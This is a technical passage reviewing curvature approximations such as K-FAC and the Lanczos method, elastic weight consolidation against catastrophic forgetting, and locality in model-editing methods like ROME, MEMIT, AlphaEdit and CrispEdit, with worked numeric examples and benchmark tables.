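A block-diagonal estimate keeps the interactions between weights in the same layer and sets all others to zero. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, then compresses each block. At each token, a layer's gradient is the outer product of s, the gradient with respect to the layer's output, and a, the layer's input activations. If we treat tokens separately, the exact block is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. K-FAC averages aaᵀ and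 ssᵀ separately to get two small matrices, A and S, and uses A ⊗ S as the block. If D is the change in the layer's weight matrix, the layer adds ½Tr(DᵀSDA) to the forecast.

K-FAC thus replaces an average of products with a product of averages, which is correct only if the activations and gradients are unrelated. Suppose a neuron is active on 1% of tokens, and the loss is sensitive to its outgoing weight only on those tokens. If a² and s² are both 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere, the true curvature is 0.01, but K-FAC gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

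Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) would get this case right. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, the directions that K-FAC treats as independent, and makes another pass over the data to measure the average squared gradient along each. It does not correct errors in the directions themselves.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* fitted EK-FAC to the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that process each token separately, in models with up to 52 billion weights. It left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. A forecast from such an estimate would miss any damage caused by changes to attention, where developers often apply LoRA.

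*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) measured the effect of each simplification on networks that classified 8 × 8 images of digits and were small enough for the true Hessian to be computed. It used each curvature estimate in influence functions to predict the effect of leaving out half of the training data, then checked the predictions with about 5,000 retrainings per setting.

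Better curvature estimates generally gave better predictions. In eight-layer networks trained for 1,000 epochs, replacing full layer blocks with K-FAC caused 92% of the approximation error, and ignoring interactions between layers caused the other 8%. Yet ignoring those interactions accounted for 47% of the loss in prediction quality. A small error in the curvature matrix can therefore make predictions much worse if it affects the directions that matter for them.

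### Random projection

Random projection compresses the gradients instead of simplifying the curvature matrix. The forecaster multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces its billions of entries to a much smaller number, k, while roughly preserving the gradients' lengths and the angles between them. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions, combines this compression with K-FAC and EK-FAC.

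The Fisher forecast is half the average of (g·Δ)² over the sampled gradients g, so a forecaster can estimate it from the shortened versions of g and Δ. With a Gaussian random matrix, however, the noise adds about ‖Δ‖² × Tr(F) / (2k) to the forecast, which is the random-direction baseline with k in place of n. For a model with 8 billion weights and k = 10,000, the added amount is 800,000 times the baseline.

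The forecast mostly reflects Tr(F), and so ranks behaviors by their general fragility, unless the update affects a behavior far more than a random update would. The forecaster can subtract the average excess, but the random scatter around it remains.

### Spectra of very large models

The Lanczos method uses Hessian-vector products to estimate the eigenvalues of H, which are its curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. It starts with a vector, multiplies it by H, removes the parts that lie along earlier vectors, and repeats. After m steps, this produces a small m × m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of H, starting with the most extreme ones. With a random starting vector, the result shows roughly how many directions are sharp and how many are flat. To see how a particular update lines up with those directions, the forecaster also needs to save the vectors.

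*HessFormer* (2025) applied the method to a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, and Granziol and Juarev applied it to OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion. Both runs took only about 10 steps. In longer runs, rounding errors create false duplicate eigenvalues unless one stores every earlier vector, each as large as the model.

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) took 1,200 steps on a much smaller model, with 150 million weights, and computed each product over 10 million tokens. The stored vectors filled 750 gigabytes across 16 H100 GPUs. By their rule of thumb, m steps can resolve eigenvalues down to 1/m² of the largest, so 1,200 steps cover a range of more than a million to one, compared with a hundred to one for 10 steps. Increasing the data to 100 million tokens made no significant difference.

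Beyond the sharpest several thousand directions, the eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix fell slowly, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to 1/i. If the whole spectrum followed this rule, the sharpest 1,000 of 150 million directions would hold only about 39% of the total curvature. An estimate using only those directions could miss a lot of damage. But this spectrum is for general web text, and a narrow behavior such as refusal may have far fewer sharp directions.

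### Interactions between layers

K-FAC and EK-FAC assume that curvature between layers is negligible. To test this, Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights by a random vector. They then set the vector's entries to zero outside one layer, multiplied again, and compared the two results for that layer. Without interactions between layers, the results would be identical. The average difference was 94% of the length of the full result, and the cosine similarity was 0.31. For a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion weights, the difference was 121% and the similarity was almost zero.

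The Qwen result looks like real interaction between layers, but the DeepSeek result may be mostly numerical noise. The vector's entries in different layers are independent, so the within-layer and cross-layer parts of the result should be roughly perpendicular. For Qwen, a difference of 94% then implies a similarity of 0.34, close to the measured value. Interaction would not normally push the difference well above 100%, but two noisy measurements easily could.

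However, some evidence suggests that the Hessian entries linking different blocks are small. *CommuteProp* (2026) reports that in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the median entry between blocks was only 7% of the median within a block. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that some off-diagonal blocks become negligible as the number of output classes grows, and a language model has a class for every token in its vocabulary. But the proof covers only very shallow networks, and many small entries can still add up.

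Merging neighboring layers into larger blocks does not look like a solution either. *Layers Matter* (2026) measured two image classifiers and found that distant layers interacted more strongly on average than adjacent ones.

### A test on compressed models

*Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov, September 2026) tested whether curvature predicts damage from compression, rather than from fine-tuning. It approximates the empirical Fisher for a group of layers as a sum of Kronecker products, then replaces the approximation's diagonal with the exact one. The estimate includes interactions between layers, but its memory use grows only linearly with model size. Computing it with one Kronecker product took 40 minutes on one H100 for a model with about a billion weights. On a network of 8,000 weights, the estimate matched the true Hessian with an R² of 0.42 using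 16 products and 0.18 using one.

They applied the method to OPT-350M, Qwen2-0.5B, OLMo2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B. Because they used only Wikipedia text as reference data, the test could identify fragile layers but not fragile behaviors. They found substantial curvature between layers, especially between the MLPs and the value projections, which are the attention matrices that determine what information each token passes on.

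They then rounded the weights of one layer type at a time to 4 bits, or set half of them to zero, and measured the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token). The layers with the highest estimated curvature generally showed the most damage per weight. Total damage can look quite different because it also depends on layer size, and value projections are often small. Setting 90% of their weights to zero lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 11.7 points in Qwen2-0.5B, more than doing the same to any other layer type. In Qwen2.5-7B the drop was only 3.2 points, compared with 34.1 for one of the MLP matrices.

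Damaging two strongly coupled layer types together also raised perplexity by more than the sum of the separate increases. The quadratic forecast offers an explanation. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes to the two layers, their joint damage is

½Δ₁ᵀH₁₁Δ₁ + ½Δ₂ᵀH₂₂Δ₂ + Δ₁ᵀH₁₂Δ₂

The last term is the interaction that layer-by-layer methods omit. Among pairs of an attention layer and an MLP, those with the highest estimated coupling had the largest excess damage. The output projections, which carry the results of attention to the rest of the model, didn't fit this pattern. They had low estimated curvature, but pairs that included them suffered considerable damage. Yusupov and colleagues suggest that compression changes these weights too much for a local approximation to work.

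The excess damage is weaker evidence of interaction than it seems, because perplexity grows exponentially with loss. If a model starts with a perplexity of 10 and damaging either of two layers adds 0.5 to its loss, each change alone raises perplexity by 6.5. If the increases in loss add up, both changes together raise perplexity by 17.2, which is 4.2 more than the sum of the separate increases. This effect is largest for the layers that are most fragile on their own, so it could produce much of the observed pattern without any interaction. Also, if the rounding errors in two layers are unrelated, the interaction term should average out to about zero. Reporting the excess in loss instead of perplexity would have made the test much more convincing.

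A repair experiment doesn't have this problem, because every repair starts from the same damaged model. The researchers compressed all of the MLPs and then fine-tuned one type of attention matrix at a time. Training the value projections recovered the most performance, while training the query or key projections, which determine the attention weights, helped little. Fine-tuning with LoRA gave the same ranking. These results fit the estimated coupling with the MLPs, although value projections might be the most useful attention matrices to train even in an undamaged model.

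## Elastic weight consolidation and forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of an earlier ability when a neural network learns a new one. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989. If a network learns task A and then trains only on task B, nothing discourages changes to the weights that A depends on. Mixing A's examples into the training for B solves the problem, but a developer may no longer have them, and the amount of data to store and replay grows with every task.

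Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, replaces the old examples with a stored estimate of curvature. During training on B, it adds a penalty for changing weights that A is sensitive to. This penalty is a quadratic forecast of the damage to A. Van de Ven notes that a large share of continual-learning studies still include EWC as a baseline. EWC's long record contains some evidence about how good such forecasts are, but less than its success at preventing forgetting might suggest.

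### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as inference about which weights are probable given the data. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps most clearly. If D_A and D_B are the two datasets, Bayes' rule gives:

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − constant

The first term on the right is the negative loss on B, summed over all examples. The second is the log-probability of the weights given only A's data, and it contains all the relevant information about A. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, because that would require the loss on A at every possible setting of the weights.

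EWC approximates it near θ_A, the weights at the end of training on A. If θ_A is a minimum, the slope there is zero, and the second-order expansion leaves

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ + constant

where Δ = θ − θ_A and H is the Hessian of the summed loss on A. This step, called the Laplace approximation, treats the probability of the weights as a Gaussian, or bell curve, centered on θ_A. The curve is narrow in sharp directions and wide in flat ones.

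If the network predicts A's labels almost perfectly, H is close to N_A × F, where N_A is the number of examples and F is the Fisher matrix. EWC keeps only the diagonal entries Fᵢ and replaces N_A with an adjustable number λ. The loss for training on B is then:

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²

The second term pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring with stiffness λFᵢ. Apart from the factor λ, it equals the quadratic forecast ½ΔᵀFΔ with a diagonal Fisher matrix. At every training step, EWC recomputes this forecast for the update so far and uses it as a penalty to limit the update.

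If the forecast were accurate, the theory would also determine λ. With L_B averaged over examples, λ would equal N_A/N_B, which is 1 for two datasets of the same size. In practice, researchers try several values and keep the one that works best, which can be in the hundreds or the millions.

### Digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. Each task used the same images but shuffled their pixels in a different fixed order, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. A network with two hidden layers of 400 units learned three of these tasks in turn, with 20 passes through the data for each. With plain training, it forgot the first task as soon as it began the second. A uniform penalty, which pulled every weight back equally hard, reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the second task. With EWC,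 the network learned and retained all three tasks. In a longer sequence of tasks, the error grew only modestly. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper that reuses the original title. They also found much less forgetting with EWC than with plain training, though the network was slightly worse at learning new tasks.

In the second test, an agent learned ten Atari video games in alternating blocks. Its score on each game ranged from 0 for random play to 1 for human level, and was capped at 1. With plain training, its total over the ten games stayed below 1 because it never learned to play more than one. It learned several with EWC, but scored lower than ten separate networks trained on one game each. The researchers found by search that multiplying the Fisher values by 400 worked well.

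They also measured whether two tasks depend on the same weights. They scaled each task's Fisher diagonal to sum to 1, then calculated an overlap equal to Σᵢ√(FᵢF′ᵢ), where F and F′ are the scaled diagonals. The overlap is 1 if the diagonals are identical and 0 if the tasks use entirely different weights. For the two-weight model of arithmetic and translation, it would be 0.14. In a network with six hidden layers, two digit-recognition tasks that differed only in a small square of pixels overlapped heavily in every layer. When nearly all the pixels differed, the overlap was small in the early layers and larger near the output, where both tasks use the same ten labels. The overlap helps explain how one network can hold several tasks, but it doesn't account for how training changes the weights, so it can't be used to predict how much training on one task will damage another.

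A further experiment tested the curvature estimate directly. The researchers trained an agent on one game, added random noise to its weights and measured how far its score fell. They compared three kinds of noise:

- uniform noise, equally strong on every weight
- inverse-Fisher noise, strongest on the weights with the lowest Fisher values, which are the ones EWC leaves free to move
- null-space noise, only on weights that had no effect on the output according to the Fisher estimate

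Inverse-Fisher noise always did less harm than uniform noise of the same size, so the Fisher diagonal carried information about which weights mattered. Null-space noise did as much harm as inverse-Fisher noise, although it should have done none. The researchers concluded that their method underestimated the uncertainty about which weights were unimportant.

The Fisher estimate can wrongly mark weights as safe to change. One plausible reason is that a neuron that never fires on the sampled data gives its weights a Fisher value of zero, even though a large enough change to those weights can make it fire. Such errors matter more in EWC than in ordinary fine-tuning because the penalty steers the update toward the wrongly marked weights.

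### More than two tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed adding one penalty centered on the weights after task A and another centered on the weights after task B. Huszár objected that this counts A twice, because the weights after B are already a compromise between A and B.

To see the problem, suppose a model has one weight θ, with loss ½θ² on task A and ½(θ − 1)² on task B. Training on A gives θ = 0, and then training on B with an EWC penalty gives θ = 0.5, which minimizes the sum of the two losses. For the third task, the two penalties, ½θ² and ½(θ − 0.5)², pull the weight toward 0.25, as if A mattered three times as much as B. Huszár's correction uses a single penalty that adds the two curvatures and is centered on the latest weights, 0.5. Its storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks. In a 2018 reply, the original team defended their penalty as empirically valid,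 but Huszár had already pointed out that tuning a separate λ for each task could hide the bias in experiments.

Tuning can't repair the forecast, however. Suppose the third task moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.25. The penalty centered on 0.5 predicts that the loss on B will rise by 0.031, but it actually rises by 0.156, five times as much. The compromise at 0.5 is not B's own minimum, so the forecast leaves out a slope that isn't zero. Huszár derives a corrected center for each task's penalty:

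center for B = [(F_A + F_B)θ_B − F_A θ_A] / F_B

θ_B denotes the weights after training on B, and each λ is 1. The formula gives (2 × 0.5 − 0)/1 = 1, which is B's true minimum, so the predicted rise is exactly right.

Other successors changed the curvature estimate. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) applied the same Bayesian argument but replaced the diagonal with K-FAC. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studied image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. In a model small enough for the full empirical Fisher matrix to fit in memory, the diagonal captured almost none of the matrix, with a relative error near 1. A matrix built from a single direction, the average gradient, was more accurate when the pictures were very noisy. Penalizing movement in that direction while also training on generated examples of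 old tasks more than halved forgetting on ImageNet, a large photo collection.

That penalty is proportional to (h·Δ)², where h is the average gradient. The Laplace derivation assumes that h is zero, so this variant works by penalizing movement along a slope that the derivation leaves out.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, makes a similar point about ordinary EWC, which usually relies on the empirical Fisher. With the empirical Fisher, ΔᵀFΔ is the average of (gᵢ·Δ)² over the old examples, where gᵢ is the gradient for example i. Since gᵢ·Δ is the first-order change in that example's loss, EWC penalizes the square of that change and treats a decrease of 0.1 the same as an increase of 0.1. This is reasonable for a method meant to keep everything the same, but the penalty doesn't use curvature or predict whether the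 loss will rise.

Because EWC uses the empirical Fisher, it also gives little weight to examples the model already fits well, even though later training can still make the model fail on them. Wiest largely removes this effect by dividing each example's contribution by the squared length of the loss gradient at the model's outputs. Across ten held-out task orders of an image benchmark, this raised final accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). On a language benchmark, the two versions did about equally well.

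### EWC in language models

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, used EWC to teach Lithuanian to the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They trained all the weights on a tenth of a large collection of Lithuanian web text. They computed the Fisher values on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, which stood in for the model's existing knowledge. They tried λ values of 0, 10², 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹².

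Without the penalty, accuracy fell substantially, and the model lost much of its ability to solve grade-school math problems. EWC reduced forgetting on all seven English benchmarks and improved results on five of the seven Lithuanian versions. The model kept its math ability only when λ was above about 10⁶, and at 10¹² it hardly changed from the original. The useful range was wide, but its edges are uncertain because adjacent tested values of λ differed by up to a factor of a thousand. The derivation is little help in choosing λ here because exam questions were used in place of the pretraining data.

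These results show that the penalty protected knowledge, but not that the Fisher values were responsible. The only baselines were the original model and training without a penalty. A uniform penalty might also have preserved English by keeping all the weights close to their old values. The math result is similarly ambiguous, because either the curvature for exam questions also reflects which weights matter for math problems, or a strong enough penalty protects almost anything.

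Wiest reports a smaller benefit for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights that learned a sequence of language tasks. With the best settings found, EWC raised the final score from 57.6% to 59.7% and reduced forgetting from 11.4 to 7.6 points.

EWC did much worse over a longer sequence of tasks. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to train a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 100 sets of questions in sequence. One dataset paired random strings, another contained facts about invented people and places, and the third contained real questions that the model had previously failed. They then measured how many answers from all 100 sets the model could still give. Their version of EWC kept a single penalty around the latest weights, much as Huszár recommends.

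| Method | Random strings (%) | Invented facts (%) | Real questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| EWC | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Replay of generated examples | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Best method overall | 18.5 | 41.8 | 44.3 |

Synaptic intelligence uses the same kind of penalty as EWC, but it measures a weight's importance by how much changes to that weight lowered the loss during training. The best method combined synaptic intelligence, replay and self-distillation, which keeps the model's outputs close to those of its previous version. It also merged each finished LoRA update into the main weights before starting a new one.

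EWC also made new material harder to learn. Right after training on a set of invented facts, the model answered 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 96% without the penalty. A stronger penalty would probably have lowered that score further, and a weaker one would probably have protected less of the model's earlier knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tested only λ = 1,000, so their results don't show the best that EWC could do. They also note that normalizing the Fisher values differently would have changed the penalty's effective strength by several orders of magnitude.

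### Why protection is weak evidence of prediction

A penalty can work even if its damage estimates are badly scaled, because tuning λ compensates for the error. In van de Ven's digit experiments, training with a penalty based on the badly scaled batch version of the Fisher reached 99.1% accuracy, the same as with the exact version, compared with 85.4% without a penalty. But tuning λ requires fine-tuning the model several times and measuring what it forgets, which a forecast is supposed to avoid.

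The penalty can also fail when the curvature is correct and the forecast is accurate. Suppose the new task requires moving a weight by 0.2, and the old task has a curvature of 50 along it. The forecast damage is ½ × 50 × 0.2² = 1. A penalty that halves the movement reduces the damage to 0.25 but leaves the new task half learned. No value of λ both preserves the old task and teaches the new one, because the tasks conflict.

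EWC also compares how much different weights matter for one behavior, while a forecaster compares how much an update will damage different behaviors. If the Fisher values for arithmetic are all ten times too high, they still rank the weights correctly, but a forecaster may wrongly conclude that the update threatens arithmetic more than honesty. Zhang and colleagues rescaled each task's Fisher values to the same average because the raw sizes varied so much between tasks. This is sensible for a penalty, but it discards information that a forecaster would need to rank the tasks.

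The best evidence that Fisher values are informative comes from comparisons with a uniform penalty. The original digit experiment included such a comparison. Li and colleagues also found that EWC worked better than a uniform penalty, whether it used a calculated Fisher diagonal or Adam's running averages. Adam's averages did slightly better, even though they estimate curvature more crudely. The ranking of weights within a task therefore seems to be informative, but most of the benefit doesn't require an accurate curvature matrix.

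A penalty may help even when its ranking of weights has lost most of its meaning. When Zhang and colleagues merged a LoRA update and started a new one, the importance values from synaptic intelligence stayed attached to the same rows and columns, which now held newly initialized parameters. The penalty still raised retention by an average of about 5.6 points on invented facts and 6.5 points on real questions across the four pairs of methods that used merging and differed only in this penalty, though it lowered retention on random strings by 2.7 points. Some information may have survived, since the values could still indicate which layers mattered more, but the improvement does not prove that the importance values were accurate.

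A direct test would compare predicted with actual forgetting. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did this for random weight changes in their noise experiment, but the results were mixed, and fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random. Watts and colleagues made the comparison for real updates, but they weren't ranking behaviors.

EWC experiments already produce most of the data needed for a ranking test. Researchers calculate Fisher values for every old task and train a baseline without the penalty, so the curvature estimate doesn't influence the baseline's update. They could save each task's values separately, use them to compute a forecast for each task from that update, and compare the forecast ranking with the measured losses. Huszár similarly proposed in 2017 that the separate penalties, with their corrected centers, could approximately track performance on each old task as the network learns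 new ones.

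## Locality in model editing

Model editing changes individual facts in a trained model by adjusting its weights, ideally without affecting the rest of its knowledge. It is targeted fine-tuning on the smallest scale. It suits the kind of ranking test that EWC experiments lack, because researchers can make thousands of small edits and check many other facts after each one. Some methods compute most of the update from a formula, which leaves a forecaster little of Δ to guess. Several of these methods also use part of a curvature matrix, usually under another name.

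### Three measures of an edit

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lionel Messi", "plays for" and "Inter Miami". An edit replaces the object. Three measures describe how well it worked:

- Reliability, or efficacy, is how often the model gives the new object when asked directly.
- Generalization is how often it does so when the question has different wording.
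- Locality, or specificity, is how well facts outside the edit stay the same.

The usual test of locality uses neighborhood prompts, which cover the same relation for a closely related subject. One edit in CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false edits, changes the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. A neighborhood prompt for this edit might test the location of another Paris museum, and the model passes if it still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome".

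The ZsRE question-answering dataset tests locality by checking whether an edited model answers unrelated questions correctly. An unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights scores only 31.9%. After Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made 2,000 edits to it in *AlphaEdit*, it scored 32.6%. The nearly unchanged score doesn't show that the edits were local, because changing every wrong answer to a different wrong answer would not have affected it. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) criticizes such tests and proposes measuring, on a continuous scale, how far the model's behavior departs from its pre-edit behavior. This measure is closer to what the Fisher matrix forecasts.

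Neighborhood prompts also miss damage to general skills, such as reasoning in steps, following instructions and stopping when the answer is complete, because they only test whether the model prefers one name to another. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, tested edited models on reading comprehension, common sense and the refusal of unsafe requests. Large numbers of edits made the models worse at all three, even though every edit concerned an ordinary fact.

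*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) found no noticeable correlation across editing methods between the success rate on the edits themselves and locality. Locality also varied greatly between subject areas and between models, so the average over all facts can be high even when some of them are seriously damaged.

### Wanted ripples and unwanted spills

Some changes outside the edited fact are desirable. If Messi moves to a new team, the model should probably also change the league he plays in and the country he lives in. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such implied changes ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 5,000 edits with six kinds of test. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, four of the tests require something else to change:

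- Logical generalization: Prince is now Nicholas's sibling.
- Composition with the new object: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's profession.
- Composition with another subject: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Nicholas.
- Subject aliasing: Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name, has the same new brother.

The other two require facts to stay the same. Under preservation, Tyka Nelson must still be Prince's sister, and under relation specificity, his mother must still be the same person.

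Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five language models. The methods usually changed the targeted fact but often failed to update other facts that depend on it. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, gave the best results.

The KL divergence counts wanted and unwanted changes alike, so an edit that changed only the target fact would score as ideal under a curvature-based method but fail four of the six tests. A forecaster therefore needs to specify which facts should change, which can't be determined from curvature.

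### The curvature in ROME and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues introduced two widely used editing methods, ROME in 2022 and MEMIT soon afterwards. Both edit the MLPs, treating the second of each MLP's two main weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. The input to W at the last token of the subject is the key, k, and the output, Wk, is the value, which helps later layers produce the object. To edit a fact, the methods find a new value that makes the model give the desired object, then change W so that it maps k to the new value.

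MEMIT edits many facts at once. It stacks their keys as the columns of a matrix K₁ and the required changes in value as the columns of U. It then chooses the matrix D to add to W by minimizing

‖DK₁ − U‖² + ‖DK₀‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. K₀ contains keys for knowledge to preserve, which editors usually compute from 100,000 facts taken at random from Wikipedia. The first term is the error on the edits, and the second is the change in the layer's output for the preserved keys. The solution, as Fang and colleagues give it, is

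D = UK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The second term is a quadratic forecast. K₀K₀ᵀ is the number of preserved keys times A, the K-FAC factor for the layer's inputs, so ‖DK₀‖² is proportional to Tr(DADᵀ). The full K-FAC forecast for a layer is ½Tr(DᵀSDA), where S is the factor computed from gradients at the layer's output. The two are equal up to a constant factor if S is the identity matrix. MEMIT therefore accounts for which inputs are common in the preserved data but treats all changes of the same size in the layer's output as equally harmful.

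ROME edits one fact at a time and requires the new value to be exact. If u is the required change in value and C is K₀K₀ᵀ, the update that changes the preserved outputs least is

D = ukᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated inputs, whose average squares are 1 and 0.01, and a single output. The edited fact has the key (1, 1), and its output must rise by 1. The shortest update that does this is (0.5, 0.5), with a forecast damage of ½(0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 0.01) = 0.126. ROME's update is about (0.01, 0.99), with a forecast of 0.005, because it mostly changes the weight for the second input, which is seldom active in ordinary text.

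ROME's update does about 25 times less damage on average than the shortest update, but it damages some facts more. For a fact with the key (0, 1), the output changes by 0.99 under ROME's update and by 0.5 under the shortest one. Weighting by the inputs' covariance reduces damage to common knowledge partly by increasing damage to unusual knowledge.

An editor can calculate such effects before applying the edit. For any other fact with key k′, the layer's output changes by

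Dk′ = u × (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The change inside the layer can be forecast before training from how similar the two keys are after adjusting for common inputs. Predicting the change in the model's answer also requires knowing how the later layers respond.

### AlphaEdit's null space

AlphaEdit (Fang et al.) replaces MEMIT's penalty with a hard constraint. It allows only updates of the form DP, where the matrix P removes every input direction that the preserved keys K₀ use, leaving only their null space. Since DPK₀ = 0, the layer gives exactly the same output for every preserved key, however large the update is. AlphaEdit also penalizes the size of the update and any change to facts edited earlier.

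In practice the guarantee is only approximate. K₀ has 100,000 columns, while a key in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 has 14,336 entries, so the preserved keys probably have at least a small component in every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as part of the null space if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is at most 0.01. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit's specificity was 67.9%, well above MEMIT's 51.6% but about 22 points below the unedited model's 89.5%.

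Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the result, with a specificity of 69.0%. When they applied up to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 but deteriorated after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage also didn't carry over evenly to newer models.

Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's null space lies inside the null space of the Gauss-Newton matrix, if both use the same layer and the same reference data. The proof follows the update through the network:

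1. If D is in AlphaEdit's null space, then Da = 0 for every reference input a, so the layer's outputs don't change.
2. The rest of the network depends on D only through those outputs, so the logits don't change either. Their predicted change, JΔ, is therefore zero for every reference example.
3. ΔᵀGΔ is an average of (JΔ)ᵀM(JΔ), where M contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. It is therefore zero too.
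4. G has no negative curvature, so ΔᵀGΔ can be zero only if GΔ is zero. The update is thus in the null space of G.

An update can have zero K-FAC curvature without lying in AlphaEdit's null space, because later layers may ignore the change it makes to a layer's output. Suppose a layer has 10 inputs, 10 outputs and therefore 100 weights. If the reference data use 8 input directions, AlphaEdit leaves 2 × 10 = 20 directions free. If only 3 output directions affect the model's probabilities, K-FAC assigns curvature to 8 × 3 = 24 directions and leaves 76 free. A summary in the paper calls AlphaEdit's null space a strict subset of K-FAC's, but the proof allows the two to be equal, which they are if every change in the layer's output affects the model's probabilities.

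The result also concerns exact null spaces, but both methods use cutoffs in practice. A direction with very little input activity may pass AlphaEdit's cutoff and still have substantial curvature if the model is very sensitive to the corresponding outputs.

### CrispEdit

CrispEdit, which Ikram and colleagues published in February 2026, uses the extra freedom that the proof identifies. It treats editing as a constrained problem: minimize the loss on the edits while keeping the model's other capabilities within a tolerance ε. Measuring the change in capabilities by the Bregman divergence turns the constraint into

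ΔᵀGΔ ≤ ε

where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix for the reference data. EWC uses a similar expression as a penalty, so the new task can outweigh it. Here it is a limit.

CrispEdit doesn't enforce the limit directly. Instead, it removes the sharpest directions from every training step. A threshold γ determines how many, so that γ = 0.9 removes the directions that together hold 90% of the estimated curvature. With K-FAC, the method works as follows for each layer:

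1. Before editing, compute the factors A and S on the reference data and find their eigenvectors.
2. At each step, compute the gradient of the edit loss and rotate it so that its rows and columns line up with those eigenvectors.
3. The curvature for each entry of the rotated gradient is an eigenvalue of S times an eigenvalue of A. Set the entry to zero if this product is above the cutoff.
4. Rotate the gradient back and use it to update the weights.

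This avoids storing a projection matrix with trillions of entries, and an editor can reuse the factors for later edits. However, it does not limit the update's length, so a long enough update along the remaining directions could still exceed ε.

Ikram and colleagues first tested the idea on LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They trained it to 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing while removing high-curvature directions. They compared the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, K-FAC, EK-FAC and the covariance of the layers' inputs, using a wide range of thresholds for each.

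The Hessian gave the best combinations of old and new accuracy, and the Gauss-Newton matrix was close behind. K-FAC and EK-FAC came reasonably close to the Gauss-Newton matrix, but the input covariance did clearly worse. This supports including S, the factor that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit leave out. However, the researchers recomputed the projection whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, whereas a forecaster working before training has only the curvature at the starting point.

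They then made 3,000 edits to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using curvature computed from Wikipedia text. The table shows results for the ZsRE edits. "Edits learned" is the share of questions that the edited model answered acceptably in its own words, as judged by another model. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems.

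| Method | Edits learned (%) | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

The GSM8K scores come from 200 problems, so their standard error is about 3 points. CrispEdit's gain in math is therefore probably noise, but the losses from AlphaEdit and plain fine-tuning are far too large to be noise.

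AlphaEdit did more damage than CrispEdit, even though its null space is meant to be the more cautious choice. Ikram and colleagues argue that the true null space is too small to hold the edits, so AlphaEdit has to use a loose cutoff to learn them. The updates then include directions that the preserved knowledge depends on.

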